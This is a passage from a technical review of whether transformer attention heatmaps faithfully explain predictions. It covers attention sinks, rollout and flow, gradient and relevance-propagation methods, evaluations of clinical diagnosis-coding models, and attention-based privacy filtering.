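The label on the heatmap is therefore usually right but incomplete. A position can take in a lot of context and still be recognisable as its original word. Brunner and colleagues also recovered the original word from 93% of the final hidden states, using a simple learned transformation and picking the closest match among the words of the same text.

This makes a low weight hard to interpret. A head in a late layer may put almost no weight on the position of "Okafor" and still receive information about the name through the position of "71", and the head's weights would not show this.

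### Content that goes around attention

The residual connection adds the old hidden state back in, and layer normalization then rescales the result. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up to their work on vector lengths, examines what share of each new hidden state comes from other positions. The measured share depends heavily on how much of the layer the measurement includes.

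| What the measurement includes | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights only | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Weights and vector lengths | 85.2% | 84.4% |
| Weights, with half the total assigned to the residual connection | 48.6% | 47.9% |
| Weights, vector lengths and the actual residual connection | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| All of these and layer normalization | 18.8% | 16.2% |

On average, a position in a BERT layer mostly keeps the information it already had, although judging by the attention weights alone, nearly all of it would seem to be replaced with information from other positions. The share that came from other positions ranged from 1.3% to 61.3% across individual positions in BERT-base.

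This differs from the finding that a word's own share drops to 30.6% after one layer because the two studies measured mixing differently. Kobayashi and colleagues measured the length of the combined context vector, in which opposing contributions cancel, and left out the feed-forward network that follows attention. Brunner and colleagues included that network and added up each word's influence separately, so nothing cancelled. Small amounts of mixing also accumulate. A position that kept 81% of its content at each of 12 layers would end with about 8% of the original.

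The residual connection passes information about "Okafor" from layer to layer at the name's own position, even if the name receives no attention weight. Only attention can move that information to other positions. If a classifier reads only the start marker, information about the name must therefore reach that marker through attention at some layer, possibly by way of other words.

### Attention sinks

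An attention sink is a token that draws a large share of the attention although it has little meaning. In models that generate text, it is usually the first token, often a start marker. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, found that in a typical prompt the largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters, puts almost 80% of its attention on the start marker. The share of heads that gave the marker an average weight of at least 0.8 was 46% in the 8-billion-parameter version, 73% in the 70-billion version and 78% in the largest. If 1,000 words share the remaining 20% of the attention, the average word gets a weight of 0.0002.

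Part of the reason is that softmax makes the weights sum to 1, so a head with nothing useful to collect still has to put its weight somewhere. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the attention sink as an outlet for this surplus. Weight placed there does little harm because, as *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports, the first token's value vectors are much shorter than those of other tokens. Its keys are also short, but they align so closely with the queries that the token still gets a high score.

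One head in the model Gemma 7B responds sharply when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise puts its weight on the start marker, which has the shortest value vector. Barbero and colleagues argue that deep models need such an idle setting because constant mixing would make the hidden states too alike. To test this, they changed one word in a prompt, for example "greatest" to "best", and followed the effect through Gemma's layers. Without the start marker, the change disturbed the other positions much more.

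That test is only moderately strong evidence, because removing the marker also gives the model an input unlike its training data. In small models that Barbero and colleagues trained with a marker always in first place, removing it raised the prediction error from 2.69 to 7.56. The models they trained on texts of different lengths provide better evidence. Mixing should be a greater problem in longer texts, and the models trained on longer texts did form more sinks, while those trained on 128 tokens at a time formed almost none.

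Attention sinks seem to form differently in different models. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces GPT-2's sink to a learned bias in the queries, the first layer's processing of position information, and the structure of the key matrix. Disrupting any of these weakened, removed or moved the sink. Other models that lack one or more of these components still have sinks.

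When Barbero and colleagues trained models with no start marker, the sink formed on whatever token came first. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) also reports sinks at the first position in models that use no such marker. If a model adds no marker and a medical note opens with a name, a sink on that name would add to the advantage that early words already have on a column-sum heatmap.

A model can be trained with almost no sink. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) added a gate that multiplies each head's output by numbers between 0 and 1, which depend on the token the head is updating. Because the gate can reduce a head's output directly, less attention has to go to a token where it does no harm. In a 15-billion-parameter model, the average share of attention on the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%, and the model predicted text slightly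 better. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) describes a way to reduce sinks in existing models, with or without further training. After fine-tuning, models using this method scored higher than models that had gates added for fine-tuning.

A gated model would produce a cleaner heatmap, but not necessarily a more accurate one. The average gate value in Qiu and colleagues' best model was 0.116, so the gates removed most of the heads' output, and the attention weights don't reflect that reduction. A word could have an attention weight of 0.6 in a head whose output the gate reduces almost to zero.

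Leaving the sink out of an ordinary model's heatmap is also risky. *BOS Summary* (2026), a study of the start token, cites recent evidence that the sink carries global information that affects what the model generates. If so, some of the content a reader wants to trace may pass through the omitted token.

### Repairing the heatmap

Attention rollout, defined earlier, is meant to correct for the mixing of information between words. In effect, it multiplies the weights along each path from an input word to a final position, then adds the products. A related method, attention flow, treats each weight as the capacity of a pipe and computes the maximum flow from the word to that position. A path with weights of 0.5 and 0.4 carries 0.2 in rollout and up to 0.4 in flow.

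Abnar and Zuidema, who introduced rollout and flow, tested them on a six-layer model that predicts whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with a placeholder and measured the effect on the prediction. In the last layer, raw attention had a rank correlation of 0.29 with these effects, compared with 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. The improvement was far smaller on a sentiment classifier based on DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, where the correlations with gradient scores were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. The first task may have been unusually favourable to the two methods, because one noun usually determines whether a verb is singular.

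Rollout still leaves out the value vectors, and it assumes that the residual connection accounts for half of every update. Kobayashi and colleagues measured the part that a position preserves as nearer to four-fifths. *AtMan* (2023), which proposes a rival method, adds that rollout does not use the model's output, so a rollout map of the Okafor note would look the same whether one asked about a heart attack or a broken leg. Flow has the same defect, and the computation it needs grows with the fourth power of the text's length, so doubling the length of a note multiplies the work by 16.

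Rollout can also make a sink worse. If every position gives 47% of its weight to the first token in each of 12 layers, rollout halves that to 23.5% to allow for the residual connection. In a model that generates text, the first token can attend only to itself, so any share that reaches it stays there. By the last layer, the first token has at least 96% of the rollout score.

Norm-weighted methods replace the raw weights with the lengths of the vectors that a head adds up. This corrects for the separator and most sinks. *GlobEnc* (2022) extends the idea by measuring the residual connection's contribution instead of assuming it is half, and by including both layer normalizations in each BERT layer. The two normalizations partly cancel each other, so counting only one gives inaccurate results. GlobEnc then combines the layers by rollout. This tracks where content went more accurately, but it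 still doesn't show whether that content made the diagnosis more or less likely.

Some methods use gradients to relate attention weights to the model's output. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) describes a method that starts from the score of one chosen answer and passes it back through the network, dividing it among the parts that produced it. In each layer, the method multiplies the share that reaches an attention weight by that weight's gradient, keeps the positive products and adds the identity matrix for the residual connection. It then combines the layers much as rollout does. *Can Vision-Language Models Count?* (2025) uses a simpler version, the gradient-weighted attention described earlier, but with negative gradients set to zero and the last several layers combined.

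Such maps are specific to one answer, and Chefer and colleagues' method outperformed attention-only methods on images and text. But keeping only positive values discards evidence against the answer. If the Okafor note also contained the words "ECG normal", they might lower the predicted chance of a heart attack, yet the map would leave them as pale as the lighthouse. The method also needs access to the model's internals, as the review *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) points out.

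### A model simple enough to solve

How much of the trouble would remain if each position held only its own word? Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, analysed a classifier with a single attention layer, no residual connections and a linear output, so no mixing takes place before the weights apply. For one head, the gradient of the output with respect to the input vector of word t is exactly

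$$\nabla_t f = \alpha_t \left[ W_v^{T} w + \frac{w \cdot (v_t - \bar v)}{\sqrt{d}}\, W_k^{T} q \right]$$

Here α is the attention weight, v the value vector, v̄ the weighted average of all the value vectors, w the weights of the output layer, q the query, and W_v and W_k the value and key matrices. The first term is the effect of changing what the word contributes. The second is the effect of changing how much attention the word receives, which matters only if its value vector differs from the average.

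They also derived an approximate formula for LIME, a method that blanks out random sets of words many times and fits a linear model to the resulting outputs. For one head, a word's LIME score is roughly

$$\beta_t \approx \tfrac{3}{2}\, w \cdot \left( \alpha_t v_t - \alpha_t^{\text{blank}} v_t^{\text{blank}} \right)$$

so it compares the word's contribution with that of the placeholder. The word's part is its weight times what the output layer makes of its value, the same product of weight and score that determined the recurrent classifiers' predictions.

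A heatmap leaves out that score, so it doesn't show whether a word's contribution is positive or negative. In one review that Lopardo and colleagues examined, every method rated "questionable" as highly important, but only LIME and one of the gradient methods marked it as counting against the film or product. Attention alone ranked "popular" first.

In this model, a word with a tiny attention weight usually has a small gradient too, because α multiplies everything in the brackets of the gradient formula. This may not hold in a deeper model, where the word can also affect the output through other positions. Lopardo and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to deeper networks. Their LIME formula also assumes long texts in which no word repeats, though it worked well in experiments on ordinary reviews.

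### Why one number per word is too few

Many attribution methods give each word one number and treat the model's output as roughly the sum of those numbers. *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues, 2024) proved that transformers cannot compute such a sum, except in trivial cases where the output is constant or depends only on the first token.

If the word "raised" adds 1 to the score, then "raised raised" should add 2. But attention takes an average, and the average of two identical value vectors is the same vector. The next layer therefore receives the same input however often the word is repeated, so the output doesn't change.

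The proof leaves out the position information that real models add to each token. With that information, a network could in principle distinguish one copy of a word from two, but Leemann and colleagues argue that no network of reasonable size could learn to undo the softmax for every possible text. They trained BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 on artificial texts whose labels followed a sum of word scores, then tested them on the word "perfect" repeated different numbers of times. The transformers' outputs stayed almost constant, while simple networks without attention learned the sum fairly well.

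Their alternative, called SLALOM, gives each word two numbers, a value v and an importance r:

$$F = \sum_i \alpha_i\, v_i, \qquad \alpha = \mathrm{softmax}(r)$$

F is the log odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the two classes' probabilities. The value is the word's effect on its own, and the importance is how strongly it counts beside other words. In one film review, "the" had a positive value but so little importance that other words easily outweighed it. When Leemann and colleagues removed up to ten random words from a text, SLALOM predicted the new output with up to 70% less error than the next best method.

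This theorem undermines word rankings less than it undermines the scores assigned to the words. SHAP, an additive method that averages a word's effect over many combinations of the others, tied with the best version of SLALOM in a test that deleted words in order of importance. SLALOM, however, describes a word by the same two numbers regardless of the words next to it, so it couldn't represent a model for which "troponin" counts as evidence for a heart attack when followed by "raised" and against one when followed by "normal".

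### The rivals are imperfect too

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is among the more principled alternatives to attention. It works backward from the output score, dividing it among the inputs layer by layer while keeping the total the same. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares two versions of LRP with leave-one-out scores. AttnLRP passes relevance back through both the attention weights and the value vectors, while CP-LRP treats the attention weights as constants and passes relevance back only through the value vectors.

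AttnLRP's rule for multiplication can provably give different explanations of the same function. The rule splits relevance equally between the two factors of each multiplication. If 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 is computed as (2 × 3) × 4, the inputs 2, 3 and 4 receive 6, 6 and 12. If it is computed as 2 × (3 × 4), they receive 12, 6 and 6. Leave-one-out gives each input 24 either way, because setting any of them to zero makes the product zero.

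They then tested the methods on BERT classifiers for short film-review sentences (SST) and full film reviews (IMDB). The table shows each method's average correlation with leave-one-out and its result on a second test. The second test removes words cumulatively, once starting with the most important and once starting with the least important. A larger gap between the two runs means the method better separates important words from unimportant ones.

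| Method | Correlation, SST | Correlation, IMDB | Removal gap, SST | Removal gap, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 1 | 0.78 | 3.14 |

Rollout did worst on both tests, far below the 0.71 it reached on missing verbs. CP-LRP came closest to leave-one-out, and You and colleagues traced much of AttnLRP's error to the step that carries relevance back through the softmax. But on the full reviews, both versions of LRP separated important from unimportant words about twice as well as leave-one-out did. Deleting one word may change little in a long review that repeats its point, as with a note that mentions a raised troponin twice. A low correlation with leave-one-out can therefore mean either that a method is wrong or that it has found words whose effect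 appears only when several of them are deleted together.

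## Do clinical models attend to clinically relevant words?

Even a perfectly faithful heatmap could highlight words of no medical value, as with the classifier that predicts heart attacks from the name "Harbour Clinic". Someone with medical knowledge has to mark the clinically relevant words, independently of the model, before researchers can check whether attention falls on them. Researchers have done this most thoroughly for the automatic coding of diagnoses.

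After a hospital stay, professional coders read the record and assign codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which hospitals use for billing and statistics. Models can suggest codes, but a coder checking a suggestion still has to find the reason for it among thousands of words. Developers use attention to point the coder to the right passage.

### A separate set of weights for each code

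Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2018), in *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text*, trained a model to predict which of nearly 9,000 codes apply to a discharge summary. A convolutional layer gives each position in the text a hidden state h, computed from ten neighbouring words. Each code c has its own learned vector u, which produces a separate set of attention weights for that code:

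$$\alpha_c = \mathrm{softmax}(H^{T}u_c), \qquad v_c = \sum_n \alpha_{c,n}\,h_n, \qquad \hat{y}_c = \sigma(\beta_c \cdot v_c + b_c)$$

H holds all the hidden states, v is their weighted sum for code c, and β and b turn that sum into a probability. In the Okafor note, the model could put the weight on "troponin raised" for a heart attack code and on other words for a high blood pressure code. Separate weights for each code are easier to check, because a reader can judge whether the highlighted words support that code. But softmax makes every code's weights sum to 1, so the model produces a heatmap of the note even for pregnancy codes.

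A physician judged the explanations for 100 predicted codes. For each code, he saw four short snippets, each picked by a different method, without knowing which method had picked each one. He marked the snippets that adequately explained the code and could label any of them highly informative.

| How the snippet was chosen | Informative | Highly informative |
|---|---|---|
| Highest attention weight | 46 | 22 |
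| Closest match to the code's official description | 48 | 20 |
| Logistic regression on single words | 41 | 18 |
| Convolutional network without attention | 36 | 13 |

Attention did about as well as matching words to the code's description. The comparison slightly favored word matching, because Mullenbach and colleagues left out cases where no word matched, about 12% of the note–code pairs in their test set. But word matching doesn't use the model, so it would pick the same snippet whatever the model had learned. A physician's approval therefore can't establish that a snippet affected the prediction.

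Attention also selected some poor snippets. For systolic heart failure, it selected one about a leaking mitral valve, which the physician did not mark as informative. Logistic regression selected a snippet containing the words "systolic dysfunction", which he rated highly informative.

### Comparison with evidence marked by coders

The MDACE dataset, which Cheng and colleagues released in 2023, allows a larger test than one physician's opinion of 100 codes. *The Anatomy of Evidence* (Beckh, Studeny and colleagues, 2025) describes it as 302 hospital admissions in which professional coders marked 9,499 pieces of text, averaging about two tokens each, as evidence for particular codes. One team of coders marked enough evidence to justify each code, and another marked all the evidence it found.

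*An Unsupervised Approach to Achieve Supervised-Level Explainability in Healthcare Records* (Edin, Borgholt and colleagues, 2024) used MDACE to compare attention with other attribution methods. The model is a transformer with a final attention layer in which each code attends to the hidden states of the text, and the weights in that layer are the attention scores. Input × gradient, a gradient method, multiplies each token's input vector by the gradient of the code's output with respect to that vector. The paper also introduced AttInGrad, which multiplies the attention weight by the size of the input × gradient score, so a token scores highly only if both methods give it a high score.

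They trained each version of the model ten times from different random seeds. The table gives average plausibility, meaning agreement with the coders' markings, on 61 discharge summaries. "Codes only" is ordinary training. "Codes and evidence" training also pushed the attention weights towards the words that coders had marked.

| Method | Training | F1 | Marked tokens among the top five | Codes with nothing highlighted |
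|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Codes only | 0.366 | 40.3% | 21.1% |
| Attention | Codes and evidence | 0.422 | 45.3% | 13.5% |
| Input × gradient | Codes only | 0.316 | 36.9% | 9.5% |
| Input × gradient | Codes and evidence | 0.320 | 37.3% | 7.3% |
| AttInGrad | Codes only | 0.415 | 44.9% | 3.0% |
| AttInGrad | Codes and evidence | 0.430 | 46.6% | 1.2% |

With ordinary training, the five tokens with the most attention included 40.3% of the tokens that coders had marked. In a text of 2,000 tokens, five chosen at random would include 0.25% of the marked tokens on average. This is the best evidence that attention can find clinically relevant words, and on this measure attention also did better than the gradients. But for about a fifth of the codes, no token passed the threshold for highlighting.

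The scores probably understate how sensible the highlights were. If a summary mentioned hypertension several times, the coder might have marked only one mention, and a model that highlighted a different one would score lower. Beckh and colleagues examined the cases where a model's highlights shared no tokens with the coders' markings. In about half of them, the highlighted words still meant the same as the marked ones.

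Coders also differ from each other. Beckh and colleagues found 331 cases in which both teams had given the same code to the same note. In only 55 cases, the team that marked only sufficient evidence had marked a strict subset of what the other team marked. One would expect this to be more common, but identical markings may not have been counted.

Using AttInGrad, Beckh and colleagues also found that the best model, which had trained on the coders' evidence, highlighted at least one correct token in about 80% of cases. Far fewer highlights matched the coders' evidence exactly. Some of the extra words were medically related but weren't evidence for the code. For example, a model highlighted "acyclovir", an antiviral drug, alongside "shingles", and "anxiety" alongside "depression" for a depressive disorder. A drug the patient was already taking may hint at a disease, but doctors can't have based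 a diagnosis on a drug they gave only after making it.

A highlight can match the coder's evidence even when the model does not predict the code. The test included all 586 codes the coders had assigned, though the best model predicted only 374 of them. Where its highlights matched exactly, it gave the code an average probability of 0.61, with a standard deviation of 0.30. With a spread that wide, some of the probabilities must have been below 0.5, the cutoff for assigning a code, so the model missed some of these codes.

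### The same scores tested for faithfulness

Edin and colleagues tested faithfulness separately, using two measures that require rerunning the model. Comprehensiveness is how far the predicted probability falls when the highest-scoring tokens are missing. Sufficiency is how far it falls when only those tokens remain. A faithful method should have high comprehensiveness, because it found tokens the model needed, and low sufficiency, because it missed few of them.

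AttInGrad did better than attention on both comprehensiveness and sufficiency. It beat the gradient methods on comprehensiveness but did slightly worse on sufficiency. Attention agreed with coders more than the gradient methods did, but was worse at capturing everything the model needed.

Two explanations can also match coders' evidence about equally well but differ in faithfulness. Attention from the model trained on coders' evidence had an F1 of 0.422, and AttInGrad, applied to a model trained to predict codes with most tokens hidden, had an F1 of 0.419. Yet attention's sufficiency score was about twice as high, and a higher score means a less faithful explanation. The exact ratio may not mean much, because the two scores come from different models and Edin and colleagues warn that a related removal measure is unsuitable for comparing models.

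Punctuation partly explains why attention did poorly. Tokens without letters or digits made up 32.2% of the text but only 5.8% of the coders' evidence, and attention often ranked them among the most important. Attention's agreement with the coders also varied about three times as much between training runs as the gradients' agreement did. Attention was less plausible and less faithful in runs where more of the top five tokens had no letters or digits.

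Edin and colleagues suspect that the transformer stores information about nearby words at the positions of uninformative tokens, and that the final attention layer collects it there. Training does not penalize this, so the tokens used for storage can change from one training run to the next. If they are right, a heatmap might highlight the comma after "pneumonia" because the comma's hidden state contains the diagnosis. Deleting the comma would then have little effect, since "pneumonia" would still be in the text.

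Ignoring these tokens is an easy partial fix. When Edin and colleagues set the tokens' scores to zero, attention's F1 rose from 0.365 to 0.402, still below AttInGrad's 0.424 after the same correction.

*Beyond Label Attention* (2024) describes another approach to diagnosis coding, which breaks hidden states down into a dictionary of simpler features that people can interpret. These features clarified what more than 90% of the medically irrelevant tokens stood for. A medically irrelevant word on a heatmap may therefore mark a position that holds relevant information.

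### Heatmaps shown without a test

Many clinical studies display attention weights without comparing them with expert markings or testing how predictions change when words are removed. In *Prediction of coronary artery bypass graft outcomes using a single surgical note*, Del Gaizo, Sherard and colleagues (2024) predicted death or serious complications after heart bypass surgery from the notes of 1,738 patients. Their main model is a convolutional network that uses attention only to adjust the vectors for the results of two kidney tests, creatinine and blood urea nitrogen (BUN), based on the few tokens around each number.

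They published the weights of all five heads for short test phrases. One phrase consisted of a date placeholder, "creatinine", "6.3" and "(H)", which marks a high result. Two heads put a weight of 1.0 on the date placeholder. The other three put nearly all their weight on "creatinine", "6.3" and "(H)" respectively. The placeholder's average weight was 0.40, and each of the others averaged about 0.20. When "BUN" replaced "creatinine", a third head switched to the placeholder, which raised the placeholder's average to 0.60.

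A heatmap of this phrase would highlight the date most, ahead of the test result, and dates are legally recognised identifiers on the HHS checklist. But the heads could not have been using the actual date, because the same placeholder had replaced every date. They may have been responding to the layout of the notes, in which dates often appear next to laboratory results.

The weights also come from a step that may not matter much to the prediction. With the attention step, the model had an average AUC of 0.821, where AUC is the chance that it ranks a random patient who had complications above one who did not. A version without the step scored 0.808, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.067). The attention step did change how the model represented the numbers. The vectors for a low BUN of 3.4 and a high creatinine of 3.8 were almost identical before the step, with a correlation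 of 0.999, but had a correlation of −0.876 after it. This is good evidence that the model used the context, but it doesn't show that the date contributed anything.

In *Classifying American Society of Anesthesiologists Physical Status*, Chen, Ruan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 model to grade patients' health before surgery. They averaged the final layer's attention weights over all heads and ranked phrases by the attention each received from the output position. For one patient, the top 30 phrases included "cirrhosis", "nonhealing", "diabetes" and "72-year-old". The researchers concluded that the model focuses on such terms in a way that mirrors clinical reasoning.

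The evidence for that conclusion is thin. The published heatmaps cover one patient from each of three grades. The input was also full of clinical terms, because the researchers had converted laboratory values into phrases such as "renal impairment" and removed common English words from the discharge notes. Thirty phrases picked at random from such a text would include many medical ones, and the study gives no random baseline. Two anesthesiologists rated the model's written explanations without knowing which model had produced them, but they did not rate the attention maps. Chen, Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that some heavily weighted tokens were nonspecific or administrative, and they advise treating the maps as exploratory.

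The same study also ran a more informative test, which removed the planned type of anesthesia from the input. An anesthesiologist chooses this partly based on how ill the patient seems. Without it, the model's F1 fell from 0.780 to 0.734, so part of the model's accuracy came from a doctor's earlier judgement of the patient. This is hard to tell from a list of heavily weighted diseases.

Zhao, Hu and Fang (2026), in *Multimodal spatiotemporal graph convolutional attention network for dynamic risk stratification*, had twelve rehabilitation specialists rate 100 attention maps from a model that predicts risks for patients with rare diseases. The maps show weights on types of data and points in time, not on words. On a scale of 1 to 5, the specialists gave the maps an average of 3.82 for clinical relevance and 3.54 for practical usefulness. They also noted that the maps sometimes emphasized unexpected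 features without a clear clinical reason.

These ratings measure plausibility. Zhao and colleagues also removed the attention layer that combines the types of data, and F1 fell from 0.845 to 0.777. The drop shows that this layer is useful, but its weights could still be misleading, because removing the whole layer doesn't show whether the types of data with the largest weights mattered most.

*Automatic ICD-10 Coding and Training System* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes a Taiwanese system that highlights words whose attention weight passes a threshold, to teach new coders which words support a code. When eight coders tested the system's code suggestions, their median F1 rose from 0.832 to 0.922. This is good evidence for the suggestions but little evidence for the highlights, because the experiment compared coding with and without suggested codes.

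### Training attention to look sensible

Developers can also train a model to put its attention on words that look important. Lu, Reddy and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborative Graph Learning with Auxiliary Text for Temporal Event Prediction in Healthcare*, did this with TF-IDF, a standard score for how distinctive a word is of a document. The score is high for words that occur often in that document but in few others. Their model predicts future diagnoses from a patient's earlier diagnoses and clinical notes. During training, they added a penalty

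$$L_0 = -\sum_i \big(\alpha_i \log \beta_i + (1-\alpha_i)\log(1-\beta_i)\big)$$

where α is a word's attention weight and β its TF-IDF score, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. They wanted to discourage weights that don't match the scores. The penalty actually asks for something more extreme, as collecting the terms that contain α makes clear:

$$L_0 = -\sum_i \alpha_i \log\frac{\beta_i}{1-\beta_i} + \text{constant}$$

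The attention weights sum to 1, so this term is lowest when the word with the highest TF-IDF score gets all the attention. The rest of the training objective rewards correct predictions, which discourages that extreme.

Lu and colleagues show attention heatmaps for part of one note, from models trained with and without the penalty. With the penalty, "acute" and an abbreviation for a type of pneumonia received more weight, and the model treated "patient" and "diagnosis" as unimportant. They conclude that the penalty makes interpretations more accurate. But the comparison only shows that the weights changed in the direction they were trained to change. Testing whether the new heatmap is more faithful would require deleting the highlighted words from many notes and comparing the effects on the two models' predictions.

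The penalty affects how the model combines the words of the note, not just how the weights look. This model also doesn't mix words before weighting them, so a large weight on "acute" makes that word dominate the vector for the note. However, the output layer may make little use of that vector. Without any notes, the model's AUC for predicting heart failure was 84.5%, compared with 85.7% for the full model. A heatmap of the notes therefore covers only a small part of what the predictions depend on.

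TF-IDF is also a poor measure of clinical relevance, because it gives rarer words higher scores. Suppose "troponin" appears in 200 of 1,000 notes and "Okafor" in only one. If each word occurs once in the Okafor note, a common version of TF-IDF scores them in proportion to log(1000/200) and log(1000/1), so the surname scores more than four times as high. A penalty based on TF-IDF could therefore push attention towards names. Lu and colleagues' results don't show whether this would happen, because they used hospital records with patients' real names removed.

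Lu and colleagues adapted this technique from Pruthi and colleagues, who used it to hide their models' dependence on gendered words. In both cases, the developers decided in advance what the heatmap should look like, so a heatmap that matches their choice is not evidence of what drives the predictions.

The experiments on MDACE provide a better check. When Edin and colleagues trained the attention weights to match the coders' evidence, the F1 of attention rose clearly, but the F1 of input × gradient hardly changed. If the model had learned to rely more on the coders' evidence, the gradient scores should have improved too. Edin and colleagues therefore suspect that the training mostly corrected the weights and did little to change the model's reasoning. This evidence is indirect because gradients are also imperfect, but it is a reason to check any trained heatmap with a method the training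 did not target.

### When attention is a usable guide

Attention is useful for finding relevant passages if somebody then reads them. A coder who follows a highlight can judge the suggested code from the text, so a misplaced highlight wastes only a little time. Beckh and colleagues designed their measures around this use and gave partial credit for highlights within ten tokens of the right place. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2022) found in *Can Current Explainability Help Provide References in Clinical Notes* that attention picked out better supporting text than a simpler model trained to imitate the original. They still concluded that the system needed professional coders, even though it predicted codes more accurately than people did.

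Researchers have begun to use attention in the same way for text that a model writes. *Loyola at ArchEHR-QA 2025* (2025) describes a system that answers patients' questions and uses attention to select supporting evidence from their clinical notes. The best version also grouped similar text, so its success can't be credited to attention alone.

Results for one trained model may not apply to another, even one with the same design and data. Across Edin and colleagues' ten runs, attention's F1 had a standard deviation of 0.053, compared with 0.012 for input × gradient. A hospital that wants to rely on highlights should therefore test the exact model it will use on its own kind of notes, and compare the highlights with words its coders have marked. Filtering out punctuation and combining attention with gradients should both help.

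The type of diagnosis matters too. Beckh and colleagues found that exact matches were often well-defined terms such as "anemia" and "hypertension". Coders marked evidence for ordinary high blood pressure 133 times, in only 8 wordings. For a history of smoking, they marked 20 passages in 19 wordings, which should be harder for a model to learn. This fits the results for the 2019 diabetes classifier, whose weights seemed to matter most when a few words clearly indicated the disease. But attention may be most dependable where people need it least, for terms like "hypertension" that a simple word list could also find.

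Even a well-tested heatmap identifies relevant words much more reliably than irrelevant ones. Attention's poor sufficiency scores mean that the model's prediction depended on words that the final layer gave little weight. A pale word on a coding heatmap may therefore be both clinically relevant and important to the prediction.

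## Does high attention pick out identifying words?

A model learns its attention weights by getting better at its training task, such as predicting hidden words or assigning diagnosis codes. A word's power to identify someone affects those weights only if it helps with the task.

How much a word helps identify someone also depends on the other records released with the text. Suppose Harbour Clinic releases the Okafor note among its general records, and a study of retired lighthouse keepers releases the same note among its own. The occupation narrows down the patient a great deal in the clinic's records and not at all in the study's, but a given model computes the same attention weights for the note in both. Yue, Du and colleagues (2021), in *Differential Privacy for Text Analytics via Natural Text Sanitization*, give a similar example in which "breast cancer" stops being sensitive among breast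 cancer patients.

So no score a model computes from the note alone can equal identifying power. Attention weights could still correlate with it in the kinds of records hospitals usually release, but only experiments can show whether they do.

### Relevance and identifying power

The phrases of the Okafor note fall into four groups if the task is to work out the cause of the chest pain.

| | Helps to identify him | Hardly identifies him |
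|---|---|---|
| Relevant to the diagnosis | 71 | chest pain; troponin raised |
| Little or no relevance | Mr Okafor; a retired lighthouse keeper; Harbour Clinic; 3 March | seen at; with |

If a model's attention weights followed diagnostic relevance perfectly, someone who removed the most heavily weighted phrases to protect the patient would delete his age and both clinical findings but leave his name, occupation, clinic and date of visit in the note.

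A different task would change the order of the rows without making the phrases any more identifying. "Harbour Clinic" is the most relevant phrase for a model that predicts which clinic wrote a note, and "3 March" is relevant to a model that schedules follow-up visits.

Shen, Xi and colleagues (2024), in *The Fire Thief Is Also the Keeper*, measured relevance and privacy risk separately. Their system, ProSan, rewrites a prompt before the user sends it to a chatbot. It uses gradients to score how much each word matters to the answer. In one example, David, a 42-year-old man who lives in New York City, has chest pain and breathlessness, and his father, Steve, has coronary artery disease. The symptoms and the father's disease scored much higher than "David", "Steve" and "New York City".

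They also inserted personal details, such as names and occupations, into medical exam questions. The accuracy of a fine-tuned Llama 2 model barely changed, from 0.571 to 0.573. They had deliberately chosen details unrelated to the answers, so this shows only that identifying details can be irrelevant to a medical task, not how often they are.

ProSan chooses which words to replace from those that matter least to the answer, because replacing them does little damage. A filter that treats heavily weighted words as sensitive would instead start with the words that matter most.

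### Using attention as a privacy filter

Fu (2024) built such a filter in *A Different Level Text Protection Mechanism With Differential Privacy* to replace only the important words. Many text-privacy methods replace nearly every word with a random word of similar meaning, which can ruin a long medical text.

The filter runs each text through a pre-trained BERT model and averages the attention weights over all heads and layers. It then drops the start and separator markers and rescales the remaining weights. It treats the words with the highest weights, for example the top 10%, as sensitive and replaces only those words.

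It chooses the replacements with an existing method, CusText, which relies on differential privacy, a mathematical bound on how much an output can reveal about its input. CusText gives each word a set of possible replacements and picks one at random, favouring those closest in meaning. For any two words x and x′ that share a set, and any replacement y, the method M guarantees

$$\frac{\Pr[M(x)=y]}{\Pr[M(x')=y]} \le e^{\varepsilon}$$

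A smaller ε gives more privacy. Fu used ε = 3, which means one original word can be at most about 20 times as likely as another to produce a given replacement.

Fu tested the filter on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences that a model must classify as positive or negative. The table shows the model's accuracy when Fu replaced words in both the training and the test sentences.

| Share of words replaced | Highest attention weights | Lowest attention weights |
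|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.892 | 0.901 |
| 20% | 0.883 | 0.891 |
| 30% | 0.870 | 0.882 |
| 40% | 0.860 | 0.874 |
| 50% | 0.840 | 0.865 |

Accuracy was 0.905 with no replacements and 0.72 when the method could replace every word. Replacing heavily weighted words reduced accuracy more at every level, and Fu found the same pattern on QNLI, a question-answering dataset. Fu concludes that the filter selects the right words.

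The results suggest that heavily weighted words matter somewhat more for judging sentiment, but the gap is small. When 10% of the words are replaced, it is about 16 of the 1,800 test sentences, which could be chance, and at 50% it is about 45. Replacing the more heavily weighted half of the words lowered accuracy by 6.5 percentage points and replacing the other half lowered it by 4, but replacing all of them lowered it by 18.5. Much of the evidence for a review's sentiment must appear in both halves, so the model can often judge the sentiment correctly from either one.

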